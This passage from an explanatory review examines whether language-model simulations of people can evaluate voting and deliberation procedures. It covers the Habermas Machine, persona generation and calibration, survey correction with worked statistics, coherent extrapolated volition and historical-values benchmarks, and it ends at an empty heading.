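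Adding a near-copy of a statement does not split its support under this method. This matters because a language model can easily draft the same compromise several times, and under plurality those near-copies could divide their supporters and let a less popular statement win. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the researchers also chose the method because it resists strategic voting.

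However, one wrong prediction can change the winner. If the reward model predicts the ranking B, C, A for one of A's four supporters, then A beats B by 5 to 4 and C beats A by 6 to 3. B now beats A indirectly with a strength of 6, and wins. The Schulze method follows the majority's head-to-head choices whenever they form a consistent ranking, so it lacks the robustness to prediction errors that Kahng and colleagues proved for the Borda count.

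The researchers trained the reward model on real people's rankings of earlier statements. It had 1.4 billion parameters, but it predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that they had only given instructions. Both models are now old, but the comparison still suggests that data on the task can matter more than a model's size.

In the comparison with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and had one member of each group write the statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals. This test also left out the critiques. In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. Groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing with a position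 grew by about eight percentage points on average, but did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions.

These results validate the whole system more than they validate its simulated voters. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) cite tests that removed parts of the system, and they credit the simulated election with most of its success in winning endorsement. The predicted rankings were therefore informative enough to select good drafts. But participants ranked only a few statements, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred one the simulated election rejected. Every election in the study used the Schulze method, so the results can't show whether the Borda count would have done better.

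Average endorsement could also be high even if predictions are worse for some people. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the reward model may be less accurate for people from underrepresented groups or those who struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that systems that infer people's votes should be used to help a public understand itself, not to make binding decisions.

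### Representatives that leave the outcome unchanged

How closely must an agent copy a person before it can take that person's place in a procedure? Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose that replacing people with their agents should leave the collective outcome equally good for them. The agents can phrase things differently if the difference has no effect on the result. In simplified form, the criterion measures

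max over procedures τ of |E[payoff with people, τ] − E[payoff with agents, τ]|,

where a payoff is how much a participant values the outcome. A perfect set of representatives would score zero.

The maximum matters because agents may pass under one procedure and fail under another. If a town's rule always funded the park, any agent would be a perfect representative under that rule. To compare two voting rules, a designer needs agents that pass under both.

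The researchers tested the idea on the critique stage of the Habermas Machine. They trained models on data from 1,332 discussions, then replaced participants' critiques in 330 other discussions with critiques the models generated. In one example, a person worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model's critique only approved of the draft statement, while the larger one's raised the same worry. When the researchers replaced only one critique in each group, the final statement changed little, even with untrained models. They observed that the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques. When they replaced every critique, the untrained models did clearly worse than the trained ones. Replacing one person at a time can therefore make poor representatives look adequate.

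A separate model estimated the payoffs, and another language model compared the statements. No participant judged the new outcomes. Jarrett and colleagues call for human validation and say that anyone who uses such agents to improve another task must evaluate that task with real people.

Users of the Habermolt platform can check and revise the opinions their agents submit, but Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. This could mean that the agents were right or that few users checked, so the ability to revise opinions doesn't by itself show that they were accurate. Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that they were. Opinions that agents wrote unsupervised, without consulting their users, were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, with an average text similarity of 0.745 compared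 with 0.649. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, however. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same phrase.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten deliberations. Two language models judged which statements better represented each agent's user. Both gave the platform's Schulze method the highest score, but they disagreed about a statement written by one model that was told to be specific. That statement beat the standard one in 26% of GPT-5.4 mini's clear verdicts and 87% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The ranking of the other methods therefore depended partly on the judge, and only the users could have settled the disagreement.

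### Studies that stop at simulation

Finanser and Talmon (2025), in *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing*, studied rules for communities that write a document together. Members propose paragraphs and vote for or against them, and the rule keeps the paragraphs with enough support. The researchers proved that no rule can both always maximize satisfaction, measured by how well the document matches members' votes, and guarantee that the document can eventually settle. As a compromise, they designed rules that demand more support as voting goes on. One gives each paragraph the score

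x × e^(−αt(1 − x)),

where x is the share of votes in favour, t is the number of actions so far and α sets the strictness. With α = 0.1, a paragraph with 60% support scores 0.32 after 16 actions and drops out if the threshold is 0.5. A paragraph with 90% support scores 0.77 and stays.

The researchers tested the rules on agents that acted at random, agents with positions on a line, and 20 or 40 GPT-4o mini personas writing a climate policy, and left studies with people to future work. The trade-off between satisfaction and stability appeared even among the random agents, so it seems to come from the rules and is likely to appear in real communities too. But the best available combinations of satisfaction and stability changed with the size of the group, the length of the process and how divided the agents were. A particular community therefore can't use a simulation with 20 personas to determine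 how strict its rule should be.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used simulated workers to design income taxes. Up to 100 personas, run on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, chose how many hours to work. Another copy of the model set tax rates for seven income brackets and adjusted them to raise a welfare score that gave more weight to the poor. The paper reports higher welfare than under a standard formula from tax theory, but only within the simulation. In another version, the workers voted on whether to replace the model that set the taxes, and welfare rose again.

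The simulated workers' incomes matched American census data, but a tax designer mainly needs to know how people respond when rates change. The researchers built much of that response into the simulation. They wrote the formula for each worker's welfare, and some prompts told workers that cutting their hours had made them worse off and that they should work more. In one version, the workers also judged whether they were satisfied with their taxes, but the researchers assumed the size of the penalty for dissatisfaction. These workers resemble the "rational" players in the investment game, whose use in simulation produced a rule that real players liked less.

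A study that stops at simulation supports the claim that one rule will score higher than another on the chosen measure if people respond to the rules as the simulated agents did. However large the simulated gain, the study gives no independent reason to believe that people will respond this way. A city therefore can't infer from it that residents would prefer the winning rule, or even that the rule would serve them better than the current one.

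Some findings don't depend on the condition. The proof about document-writing rules holds for any voters. A designer can also reject a rule because of a fault in its logic. Finanser and Talmon point out, for example, that if a rule freezes the document after seven actions, one member can take all seven and shut everyone else out. Establishing that loophole doesn't require a human trial, though a trial might show how often people would use it.

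For other findings, the next step is a trial with people. Groups could write documents under three rules: the one that did best in simulation, one that did badly, and the one their community already uses. Including the low-ranked rule would cost more, but it is the only way to find out whether people like a rule that did badly in simulation.

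## Improving simulated populations with broader personas and human data

Researchers have tried two ways of making simulated populations more like real ones. Some broaden the personas to represent more kinds of people. Others collect a limited number of answers from real people and use them to train, reweight or correct the simulation. Broader personas can help a designer find ways a procedure might fail, but estimating how often it would fail requires human data.

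### Profiles built from census records

Studies of simulated people are hard to compare when each team writes its own profiles. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) provides 1,586 profiles that anyone can reuse, intended for testing methods of pluralistic alignment, which means training AI systems to serve people with different values instead of one average user.

They started from records in the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. Each record describes a real respondent, so it preserves combinations of attributes that separate tables of ages and incomes would lose. They then added personality scores drawn from published frequencies, and values and quirks drawn from a list they had compiled. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the demographic profiles as inconsistent and wrote the open-ended details for the rest.

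The data set also contains 317,200 pairs of answers to controversial questions, 200 for each persona. GPT-4 first answered a question without seeing the profile, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The researchers assumed the persona would prefer the rewritten version. When GPT-4 later played the personas and chose between the two, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time. These pairs can help train a personalized chatbot, but they can't replace ballots because the personas never rank a shared list of options. Someone comparing voting rules could reuse the profiles but would have to collect new rankings.

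To check the role-playing, the researchers asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas and answer ten questions each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

GPT-4's agreement with the human imitators was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If both answers to a question are equally popular, that means they agreed 80% to 90% of the time. People and GPT-4 therefore draw similar conclusions from a profile. But nobody who fitted a profile answered for themselves, and outsiders' imitations of a group can differ from what its members say, as the study of 16 identity groups found.

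Other teams have tried to make profiles richer. *DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) generates long profiles from a tree of about 8,500 human attributes, and reports a gap to real survey answers 31.7% narrower than that of other simulated citizens. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write life stories from the posts of about 3,000 users of the social network Bluesky. Only 18% of these stories contradicted themselves, compared with 63% of stories a model invented without any source, but the effect on survey answers was modest. On one Pew survey, the average distance between simulated and real answers was 0.35 for both kinds of story. On another, it was 0.38 for the stories based on posts and 0.43 for the invented ones. The human baselines were 0.06 and 0.08, so most of the error remained.

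### Matching the population's personality

A large collection of personas can still overrepresent one kind of person. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) selected personas whose questionnaire answers resembled those of real people. They started with more than 160,000 persona descriptions that a model had written from people's blogs, tweets and Reddit posts. A model then completed a personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the results with a million human responses from 223 countries and regions.

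Selection had two steps. In the first, each persona with answers x received the weight

w(x) = density of x among people / density of x among personas.

If answers like x are four times as common among people as among personas, the weight is 4. The researchers kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights. In the second step, they used optimal transport to pair personas with real people so that the total difference between their answers was as small as possible. Personas whose answers differed less from those of real people had a better chance of entering the final set of 5,000.

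On the personality questionnaire used for selection, the selected personas had 38% to 50% less error than the best competing set, depending on the model. They also had 33% less error on three questionnaires not used for selection, but most of that second gain came from the original collection of personas. A random sample of the collection had an average error of 0.239 on these three questionnaires, and selection lowered it by only 5%, to 0.226. On the personality questionnaire, selection lowered error by 29% compared with a random sample.

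Matching personality therefore does little to match other traits, and may do even less to match values. The researchers also adapted their personas to particular groups by selecting those most similar to each group and having a model rewrite them. Compared with the original collection, this reduced one measure of the distance to real answers by 72% for a health survey of American teenagers, but by only 5% to 10% for World Values Survey questions in East Asia, North America and Western Europe.

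### Covering the range of opinion

In *Persona Generators* (2026), Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind aimed to make simulated populations span the range of possible opinions, including rare ones, whereas most earlier work tried to give each opinion the right frequency. A population that matches the public perfectly may contain only one or two people with an unusual objection, and a small sample of it may contain none.

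A persona generator is a program that takes a short description of a group, such as users of food delivery apps in London, and a list of dimensions on which its members might differ. It chooses a position on these dimensions for each persona, then has a language model write a full description from each position. The researchers improved the program with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. The score combined six measures of diversity, including the size of the largest region of opinion with no persona in it.

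They then compared 100 personas with 1,000 real people on a personality test that they had not used to develop the program. The personas covered 62.9% of the human range, versus 51.5% for a public collection based on American demographics and 28.1% for personas with only a name. A separate sample of real people covered 91.1%. Of the generated personas, 98% stayed within the human range, so their variety did not come from unrealistic personas.

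The most relevant test for designers of procedures was a search for failures. Groups of 25 personas reacted to an imaginary meal service that charged $140 a week and delivered in fixed time slots. Their complaints included the problems of flatmates who shared a small fridge and of older people who needed to order by landline. The evolved generator found 76.9% of the complaint types that any method found, compared with 70.5% for the demographic collection. For a service that helps people move to London, the figures were 78.9% and 53.5%. The full list of complaints came from simulated people, so the share of real customers' complaints that the personas would have found is unknown.

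A designer could search for weaknesses in a voting or deliberation procedure the same way. Suppose one member of a 12-person panel can block any project. The designer generates 25 residents with widely spread views, and three of them would block anything that raises taxes. One such persona is enough to reveal the weakness. But the chance that a randomly drawn panel includes at least one blocker is

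1 − (1 − p)¹²,

where p is the share of residents who would block. If p were 12%, as among the personas, 78% of panels would include a blocker. If p were 1%, only 11% would. The simulation can't tell the designer which figure is closer, because the program chose how many personas to place at each extreme.

The designer also has to check that the blocker exists. Three language models rated 93% to 99% of the generated personas as realistic, but no humans rated them. Even if the search finds no failure, a type of resident that the generator missed may still cause one.

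Paglieri and colleagues point out that a researcher can resample a population with full coverage to match any target frequencies. But the researcher must first know those frequencies, which usually means asking people.

### Training, reweighting and calibration

One way to use real answers is to fine-tune the model on them. In one common approach, the model learns to reproduce how a group's answers were distributed. If a share pₖ of the group chose option k and the model gives it probability qₖ, training reduces

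Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the real shares.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training helps with a new question. They used four small or cheap models to estimate three quantities: Americans' daily calorie intake, how they compare their living standards with their parents', and how they rate the Supreme Court's political neutrality. The table gives the average error in the estimated mean, as a percentage of the true mean.

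| How the model predicted | Calories | Living standards | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile, no training | 88% | 48% | 31% |
| Trained on 22 groups' answers to 3,229 other Pew questions | 181% | 45% | 33% |
| Trained on earlier answers from the same survey | 7% | 34% | 63% |

Training on thousands of other opinion questions hardly changed the errors on the two new questions. Training on the same survey worked well only for calories, the one question the survey had asked before. Even for calories, reusing people's food records from another day gave an error of just 8%. A town's ballot is usually more like the two new questions than the calorie question.

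Training on the target question can work with data from only a few people. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, trained a model on answers from 74 of the 1,466 respondents to a South Korean survey on true and false claims about COVID-19. The model predicted how well each of the other respondents could tell true claims from false ones. Its predictions correlated with their real scores at 0.37, compared with 0.31 for the best method without training. But the correlation fell to 0.17 when the same model wrote out its answers as text instead of assigning a probability to each option. Accuracy also varied between demographic groups.

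A second use of real answers is to leave the personas alone and change how much each one counts. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, generated 300 varied agents and had them answer part of a survey. They then chose weights wⱼ so that the weighted answers came close to the published results:

real share choosing option k ≈ Σ wⱼ × (1 if agent j chose k, otherwise 0).

A penalty on the weights removed most of the agents. The researchers tested the rest on questions they had held back from the same survey. Across 14 Pew surveys, the typical error in an option's share was about 12 percentage points. Applying the same weighting to PERSONA's census-based profiles gave an error of about 17 points, worse than the 16 points for agents that a model had generated from the survey's topic alone. On one survey, counting all the agents equally instead of weighting them doubled the error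 from 9 points to 18.

This method needs no information about individual respondents, but the weighted agents no longer correspond to any identifiable part of the public. After the researchers refitted the weights, agents generated for the United States matched Hong Kong's answers better on average than agents generated for Hong Kong. The Hong Kong agents did better more often on questions where the two publics differed most. The researchers expect the weights to work for new questions only if they come from the same survey. Because the weights match only the overall shares of answers to each question, the combinations of answers across questions may still be wrong.

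Calibration goes further and changes the personas' answers. If 90 of 100 personas want the park but only 60% of residents do, the researcher switches 30 personas to other projects. The total then matches the real share, but the researcher can't tell from the real shares which 30 personas to switch. Kumagae and Kaneko used the respondent coverage gap to measure how much this helps. The gap is how far the worst-covered real people are from the most similar persona, and a value of 1 means the personas are as good as a second human sample.

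| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models, before calibration | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, after calibration | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Statistical model with links between pairs of questions (copula) | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Calibration removed between 29% and 50% of each model's excess over 1. The rest came from how answers combine within a person, which correcting each question separately can't fix. The test also favored calibration, because the researchers calibrated each demographic group to its real answers to the same questions, which a town does not have before a vote.

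### Correcting a simulation with a small survey

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many predictions with a few real answers. It corrects the final estimate without changing the simulated people. Broska, Howes and van Loon brought it into sociology as the mixed-subjects design, which uses both human participants and language-model predictions of their answers. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces the idea to the difference estimator, an older technique in survey statistics.

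The researcher needs two random samples from the same population. A large one, of N people, supplies only profiles. A small one, of n people, supplies both profiles X and real answers Y. The same model with the same prompt predicts an answer f(X) for everyone in both samples. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)],

where the first sum runs over the large sample and the second over the small one. The first term is the simulated result. The second is the model's average error on people whose answers the researcher knows. On average, the estimate equals

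E[f(X)] + E[Y − f(X)] = E[Y],

so the predictions cancel out. A model that exaggerates support by 20 points everywhere does no harm, because the small sample reveals the exaggeration.

The estimate can still be imprecise. If the model's errors vary a lot from person to person, the small sample measures their average poorly. The researcher can reduce this problem by giving the predictions a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

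estimate = (mean real answer) + λ × (mean prediction in large sample − mean prediction in small sample).

With λ = 0, the estimate is the survey result alone, and with λ = 1 it is the formula above. Krsteski and colleagues give its variance as

λ² Var(f)/N + Var(Y − λf)/n.

### A town with 400 real answers

Suppose a town wants to know what share of residents approve of a new bus route. It simulates 10,000 voters, and 62% of them approve. It also asks 400 real people, of whom 51% approve. The digital twins of those 400 people approve at 60%, so the simulation overstates support by about nine points. The unweighted correction gives

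62 + (51 − 60) = 53%.

The precision depends on how often the twins agree with the people they simulate. If they agree 70% of the time, the totals determine the number of people in each cell.

| | Twin approves | Twin disapproves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves | 162 | 42 | 204 |
| Person disapproves | 78 | 118 | 196 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share of yes times the share of no. For the 400 people alone, the variance of the estimate is

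0.51 × 0.49 / 400 = 0.000625,

which is a standard error of 2.50 percentage points.

For the corrected estimate, the difference between person and twin is 1 for 42 people, −1 for 78 people and 0 for the other 280. Its mean is −0.09 and its variance is

120/400 − 0.09² = 0.2919.

This is larger than the variance of the people's own answers, 0.2499. Adding the small contribution of the 10,000 simulated voters gives

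0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 + 0.2919 / 400 = 0.000753,

or a standard error of 2.74 points. The town would have done better to ignore the simulation. With these totals, the unweighted correction becomes more precise than the survey only if the twins match their person more than about 75% of the time.

A lower weight solves this. The best one depends on the covariance between people and their twins, which is the share of pairs that both approve minus the share expected by chance:

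162/400 − 0.51 × 0.60 = 0.099.

The variance is smallest at

λ = (0.099/400) / (0.2356/10,000 + 0.24/400) ≈ 0.40,

where 0.2356 and 0.24 are the variances of the predictions in the large and small samples. The estimate becomes

51 + 0.40 × (62 − 60) = 51.8%.

Its variance is

0.40² × 0.2356/10,000 + (0.2499 − 2 × 0.40 × 0.099 + 0.40² × 0.24)/400 ≈ 0.000527.

A survey without simulation would need 0.2499/0.000527 ≈ 475 people to be as precise, so the 10,000 simulated voters add about as much information as surveying 75 more people.

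| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people alone | 51.0% | 2.50 points | 400 |
| Unweighted correction | 53.0% | 2.74 points | 332 |
| Best weight | 51.8% | 2.29 points | 475 |

The town still can't tell whether a majority approves, because the 95% interval around the best estimate runs from about 47% to 56%. If it had relied on the simulation alone, it would have reported 62%, give or take one point.

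Even an unlimited number of simulated voters would raise the information gained only from the equivalent of 75 people to 78, because the main source of error is the small sample. Better twins would help much more. If they matched their person 85% of the time, the same 10,000 simulated voters would add the information of nearly 380 people.

### How much the correction has added in practice

Tests on real surveys show smaller gains. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two American surveys on opinions and health, using more than three million census records as the large sample. The best language models improved precision about as much as adding 3% more respondents would have. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers improved it as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents.

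The gain follows from how much of the variation in answers the predictions explain. If that share is R² and the large sample is big enough, n respondents are worth about

n / (1 − R²).

A gain of 3% therefore corresponds to an R² of about 0.03. The twins in the town explain 16% of the variance, which is optimistic for a model given only demographic facts. A two-hour interview with each of the 400 people might produce twins that good, but the method would then need the same interviews with the other 10,000. Wei and Zhu had to limit their models to facts in both the survey and the census, such as age, education and occupation.

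Krsteski and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 real answers per question. The unweighted correction was less precise than the 100 real answers alone for every prediction method. With the best weight, the average gain was between 1% and 7%, and the largest was 14%. The correction also reduced the large errors in their simulations to about 3% to 5% on average, but most of that improvement came from the 100 real answers, which would have given a roughly accurate estimate on their own.

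Correcting an accurate simulation with data from too few people can make it less accurate. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, the model's average rating of false claims was 2.02 on a four-point scale, close to the true average of 2.04. After a correction based on 74 people, it was 2.11. Correcting is still the safer choice, because a researcher without the full survey can't know whether the simulation is accurate.

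Unlike conventional statistical models, language models do not need earlier answers to a question to predict how people will answer it. In Wei and Zhu's study, GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents. A ballot with new projects has no earlier answers, so a language model may be the only source of predictions.

If the same people are used for both training and correction, the correction can miss the model's error because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a model can memorize the answers it trained on. In the town, a model that had memorized all 400 answers would predict exactly 51% approval for those people, so the measured error would be zero and the 62% estimate would remain uncorrected. A researcher can avoid this by training on some people and correcting with others. Krsteski and colleagues found that, for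 a fixed number of real answers, using most of them for the correction works better. A researcher can also divide the sample into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

### Why a new question needs new answers

The correction applies only to the quantity that the researcher measured on real people. In the town, the simulation overstated approval of the bus route by nine points, but it might understate approval of the clinic by five. Subtracting the same nine points from the clinic's result would then increase the error from five points to 14.

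Correcting the overall figure does not necessarily correct the figure for each group, because a model can overstate support among renters and understate it among homeowners. If renters make up a tenth of the sample, the error for them can be measured on only 40 real people, and the standard error for that group would be about eight points.

Simulated results are easier to correct for some voting rules than for others. A project's Borda score divided by the number of voters is an average, so the town could ask the 400 people for complete rankings and correct each project's score separately. The town can't correct the results of the method of equal shares this way, because that rule needs whole ballots, not just totals. To find out which of two rules leaves residents more satisfied, the town would also have to ask real people how satisfied they are with each result.

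Deliberation changes the simulation's error as well as the agents' opinions. In the Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors, GPT-6-luna's agents began 12.5 points above the real panel in support for resuming construction and ended 14.2 points below it. Subtracting the initial gap from the final result would have increased the error to 26.7 points. Correcting an estimate of opinion after discussion therefore requires data from real people who have had the discussion under the same rules as the agents.

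Such data are expensive, partly because people who talk to one another no longer give independent answers. If 400 participants talk in groups of ten and their opinions afterwards correlate at 0.1 within each group, they count as only about 210 independent participants, by the same calculation as for personas with correlated errors. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric analysis of research with such models, concludes that simulated subjects can amplify human ones but not fully replace them. For a new deliberative procedure, there are no human data to amplify until the first real groups have met.

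## Arguments over what simulated people can stand for

More accurate personas would not settle every dispute about these tests. Some procedures aim at values that nobody holds yet, so there are no human answers to check a simulation against. And even if a simulation predicted every resident's vote correctly, the residents themselves would not have been consulted.

### What coherent extrapolated volition asks for

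Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone at once and to much harder questions.

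| Phrase | Explanation |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | People have the relevant facts, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes |
| "thought faster" | They have more time and intelligence to find better ways to get what they want |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Desires they would disown don't count. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to outgrow hatred, the murder is not part of his volition |
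| "had grown up farther together" | They influence one another, as they would in life |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Where humanity's later choices are unpredictable, the AI leaves the options open |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish of 10% might counter a weak, confused one of 60% |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | People's own wishes determine which of their desires count |
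| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The process can rewrite or replace itself |

Three further terms describe how an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard that wish would be to explain to the person today. If spread and muddle are too high, the AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess. Yudkowsky also meant the process only as a starting point for finding out what process people would want instead, and he called parts of the essay obsolete before publishing it.

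### Why matching present opinion is weak evidence

A researcher could tell a persona to reflect for a long time and then report its conclusions, but it may report the model's trained views instead of the views the person would have developed. In the Korean experiments, agents that worked alone, writing out their own arguments, drifted towards the side that most of the model's personas already favoured. Yudkowsky warned that calling a process "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make it so. One could give that name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

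A good match with the person's present opinions does little to rule this out. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to develop people's views faithfully or to replace them with its own. A faithful model has a 90% chance of passing a test on present opinions, and an unfaithful one has an 80% chance, because it goes wrong only when it reflects. If the model passes, the probability that it is faithful rises from 50% to just

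0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Mismatches are also hard to interpret. Far fewer digital twins than participants refused the risky vaccine. A defender of the simulation could say that the twins gave the answer people would reach after more thought. That might be true, but a defender could excuse any error in the direction of the model's bias in the same way.

Yudkowsky calls a volition short-distance if the person would readily accept it once someone explained it. Researchers could partly test for this by showing people their twins' conclusions and reasons and asking whether they agree. Since people might agree only because an argument is fluent, a second group should see equally polished arguments for the opposite conclusion. If both groups agree with what they read, the test has measured how persuasive the arguments were.

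For slightly longer distances, researchers could compare the twins with a deliberative poll. Revel and Pénigaud point out that such a poll already describes a hypothetical public that has learned and discussed more than the real one. However, the poll covers only what people can learn in a few days.

The test fails at long distances, which are by definition those at which people today would find the result incomprehensible. Even if the result horrified them, that would not prove it wrong. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, whose interracial marriages would have disgusted even most abolitionists. He considers letting a "Last Judge" look at the outcome and approve or reject it before the AI acts, but doesn't settle whether people in the past should have such a veto.

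### Faults that a simulation can still find

Defenders of simulation can reply that testers don't need to know what real people value to find some faults in a procedure, because those faults show up whatever the participants' values are.

One such fault is sensitivity to the order in which proposals are compared. Suppose a procedure compares proposals two at a time and keeps the winner. If the reflected personas' majority preferences among the park, the clinic and the bus route form a cycle, whichever proposal enters last will win. A single population like this is enough to show that the procedure can give arbitrary results. But language models are also sensitive to order, so the designer should repeat the test with simple scripted agents whose preferences never change. If the result still depends on the order, the procedure is at fault.

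A simulation can also reveal how a procedure might neglect a minority. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing wishes, so a designer has to supply one, such as

weight = share of people × strength × (1 − muddle),

with strength and muddle measured from 0 to 1. A wish held by 60% of people with strength 0.2 and muddle 0.5 has a weight of 0.06. An opposing wish held by 10% with full strength and no muddle has a weight of 0.10, so the minority prevails. Now suppose the model portrays the minority less consistently than its members would speak for themselves, and its measured muddle rises to 0.5. The minority's weight falls to 0.05 and it loses. The designer has learned that the formula protects minorities only if it measures muddle equally well for everyone, without knowing what anyone would want on reflection.

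A designer can also test whether a procedure stops, as required, when there is no coherent answer, by building a population in which half the people strongly want something and half strongly oppose it. The procedure fails if it responds with a vague statement and reports agreement. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because personas tend to disagree less than real people do.

Tests like these can eliminate a bad procedure, but they can't show which of the remaining ones comes closest to what people would want.

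### Past moral change as a benchmark

Historians can observe how values have changed, even though nobody can observe the values people would reach by reflecting. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to turn that change into a benchmark. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and further trained two versions of Llama 3 on each century's text, making 18 models. The models stand in for people of their time and answer questions covering 19 aspects of morality and worldview.

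An AI system then moves through the nine centuries, learning from each model's preferences. In one challenge it has to keep up with the changing values, in another it has to anticipate the values of later centuries, and in a third its own output also influences the simulated people.

The researchers compared methods that simply adopt each century's values with methods that project the trend forward. The simplest projection draws a straight line through the last two centuries:

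predicted preference = 2 × current preference − previous preference.

Each preference is +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. If the preference switches from −1 to +1 between one century and the next, the prediction is 3, a stronger preference for the new answer. If it stays at −1, the prediction is −1. The prediction always has the same sign as the current preference, so this method can intensify a change that has begun but can't predict a new one.

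Projecting trends gave no advantage at prediction with the training method that usually worked better. The best score was 31.7 out of 45 for keeping up and 31.3 for projecting. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and acknowledge that projecting trends can't easily account for new moral concepts, which seem to have driven much of past change.

The models are doubtful stand-ins for people of the past. They were all built from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and another modern model cleaned the historical documents and translated old English into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model begins with God's sovereignty but soon describes what is true "in many monarchies", as an encyclopedia would. On some basic moral questions, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these parts of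 morality have been stable, but the answers could also be similar because all the models started from Llama 3. The researchers concede that the models' ability to reflect historical values is limited and that the text is almost entirely in English.

Newer projects avoid modern influence by training models from scratch on historical text. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1930. They note that telling a modern model to play someone from the past does not reliably remove its later knowledge. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a similar model with an earlier cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes one trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one in Classical Chinese. The Polish model can produce the antisemitism of its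 period, and the Chinese one repeats its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. A benchmark of moral change needs such views, because removing them would leave little change to measure.

A researcher could train a model on text from before 1800, have its personas reflect on slavery and see whether they turn against it. But Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to a historical model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. The surviving texts are unrepresentative, since enslaved people left far fewer than those who owned them. There is also only one actual history to test against, so a method that reproduces one known change may have done so by luck.

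*ProgressGym* gives the highest scores for anticipating later values, although Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of progress. People change their values because of learning and argument, but also because of wars, fashions and propaganda. Even a model that perfectly predicted next century's opinions would predict the effects of all of these, while coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to keep only the changes that people would endorse.

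### Whether there is a single volition to find

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the search for an objective that everyone shares. They criticize the idea, which they trace partly to Yudkowsky's essay, that people share a deep and perhaps hidden objective and disagree only because they misunderstand it. They argue that societies hold together despite lasting disagreements because they have ways of resolving conflicts, and that trying to align everyone may therefore mean that one group imposes its values on the others.

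Revel and Pénigaud similarly conclude that, in ordinary politics, no collective will exists independently of the procedure that measures it. Reasonable voting rules can produce different results from the same ballots, and people may express different preferences in public than in secret.

Yudkowsky's proposal allows for wishes that never converge, in which case the AI is supposed to hold back, so it does not quite assume what Leibo and colleagues reject. Their objection does more damage to the proposal's usefulness, because an AI that acted only where people's wishes would agree after reflection might have very little to do. It might mostly prevent things, since Yudkowsky suggested requiring less agreement to rule an outcome out than to bring one about.

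The disagreement affects what a test should measure. If there is a hidden volition, the test should measure how close a procedure's results come to it; otherwise, it should measure whether the losers continue to accept the procedure and can challenge its results. The second test would require simulated losers who can resent a defeat, organize against it or refuse to comply, as real ones sometimes do, and agreeable personas may do none of these.

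### Whether simulated people can authorize a procedure

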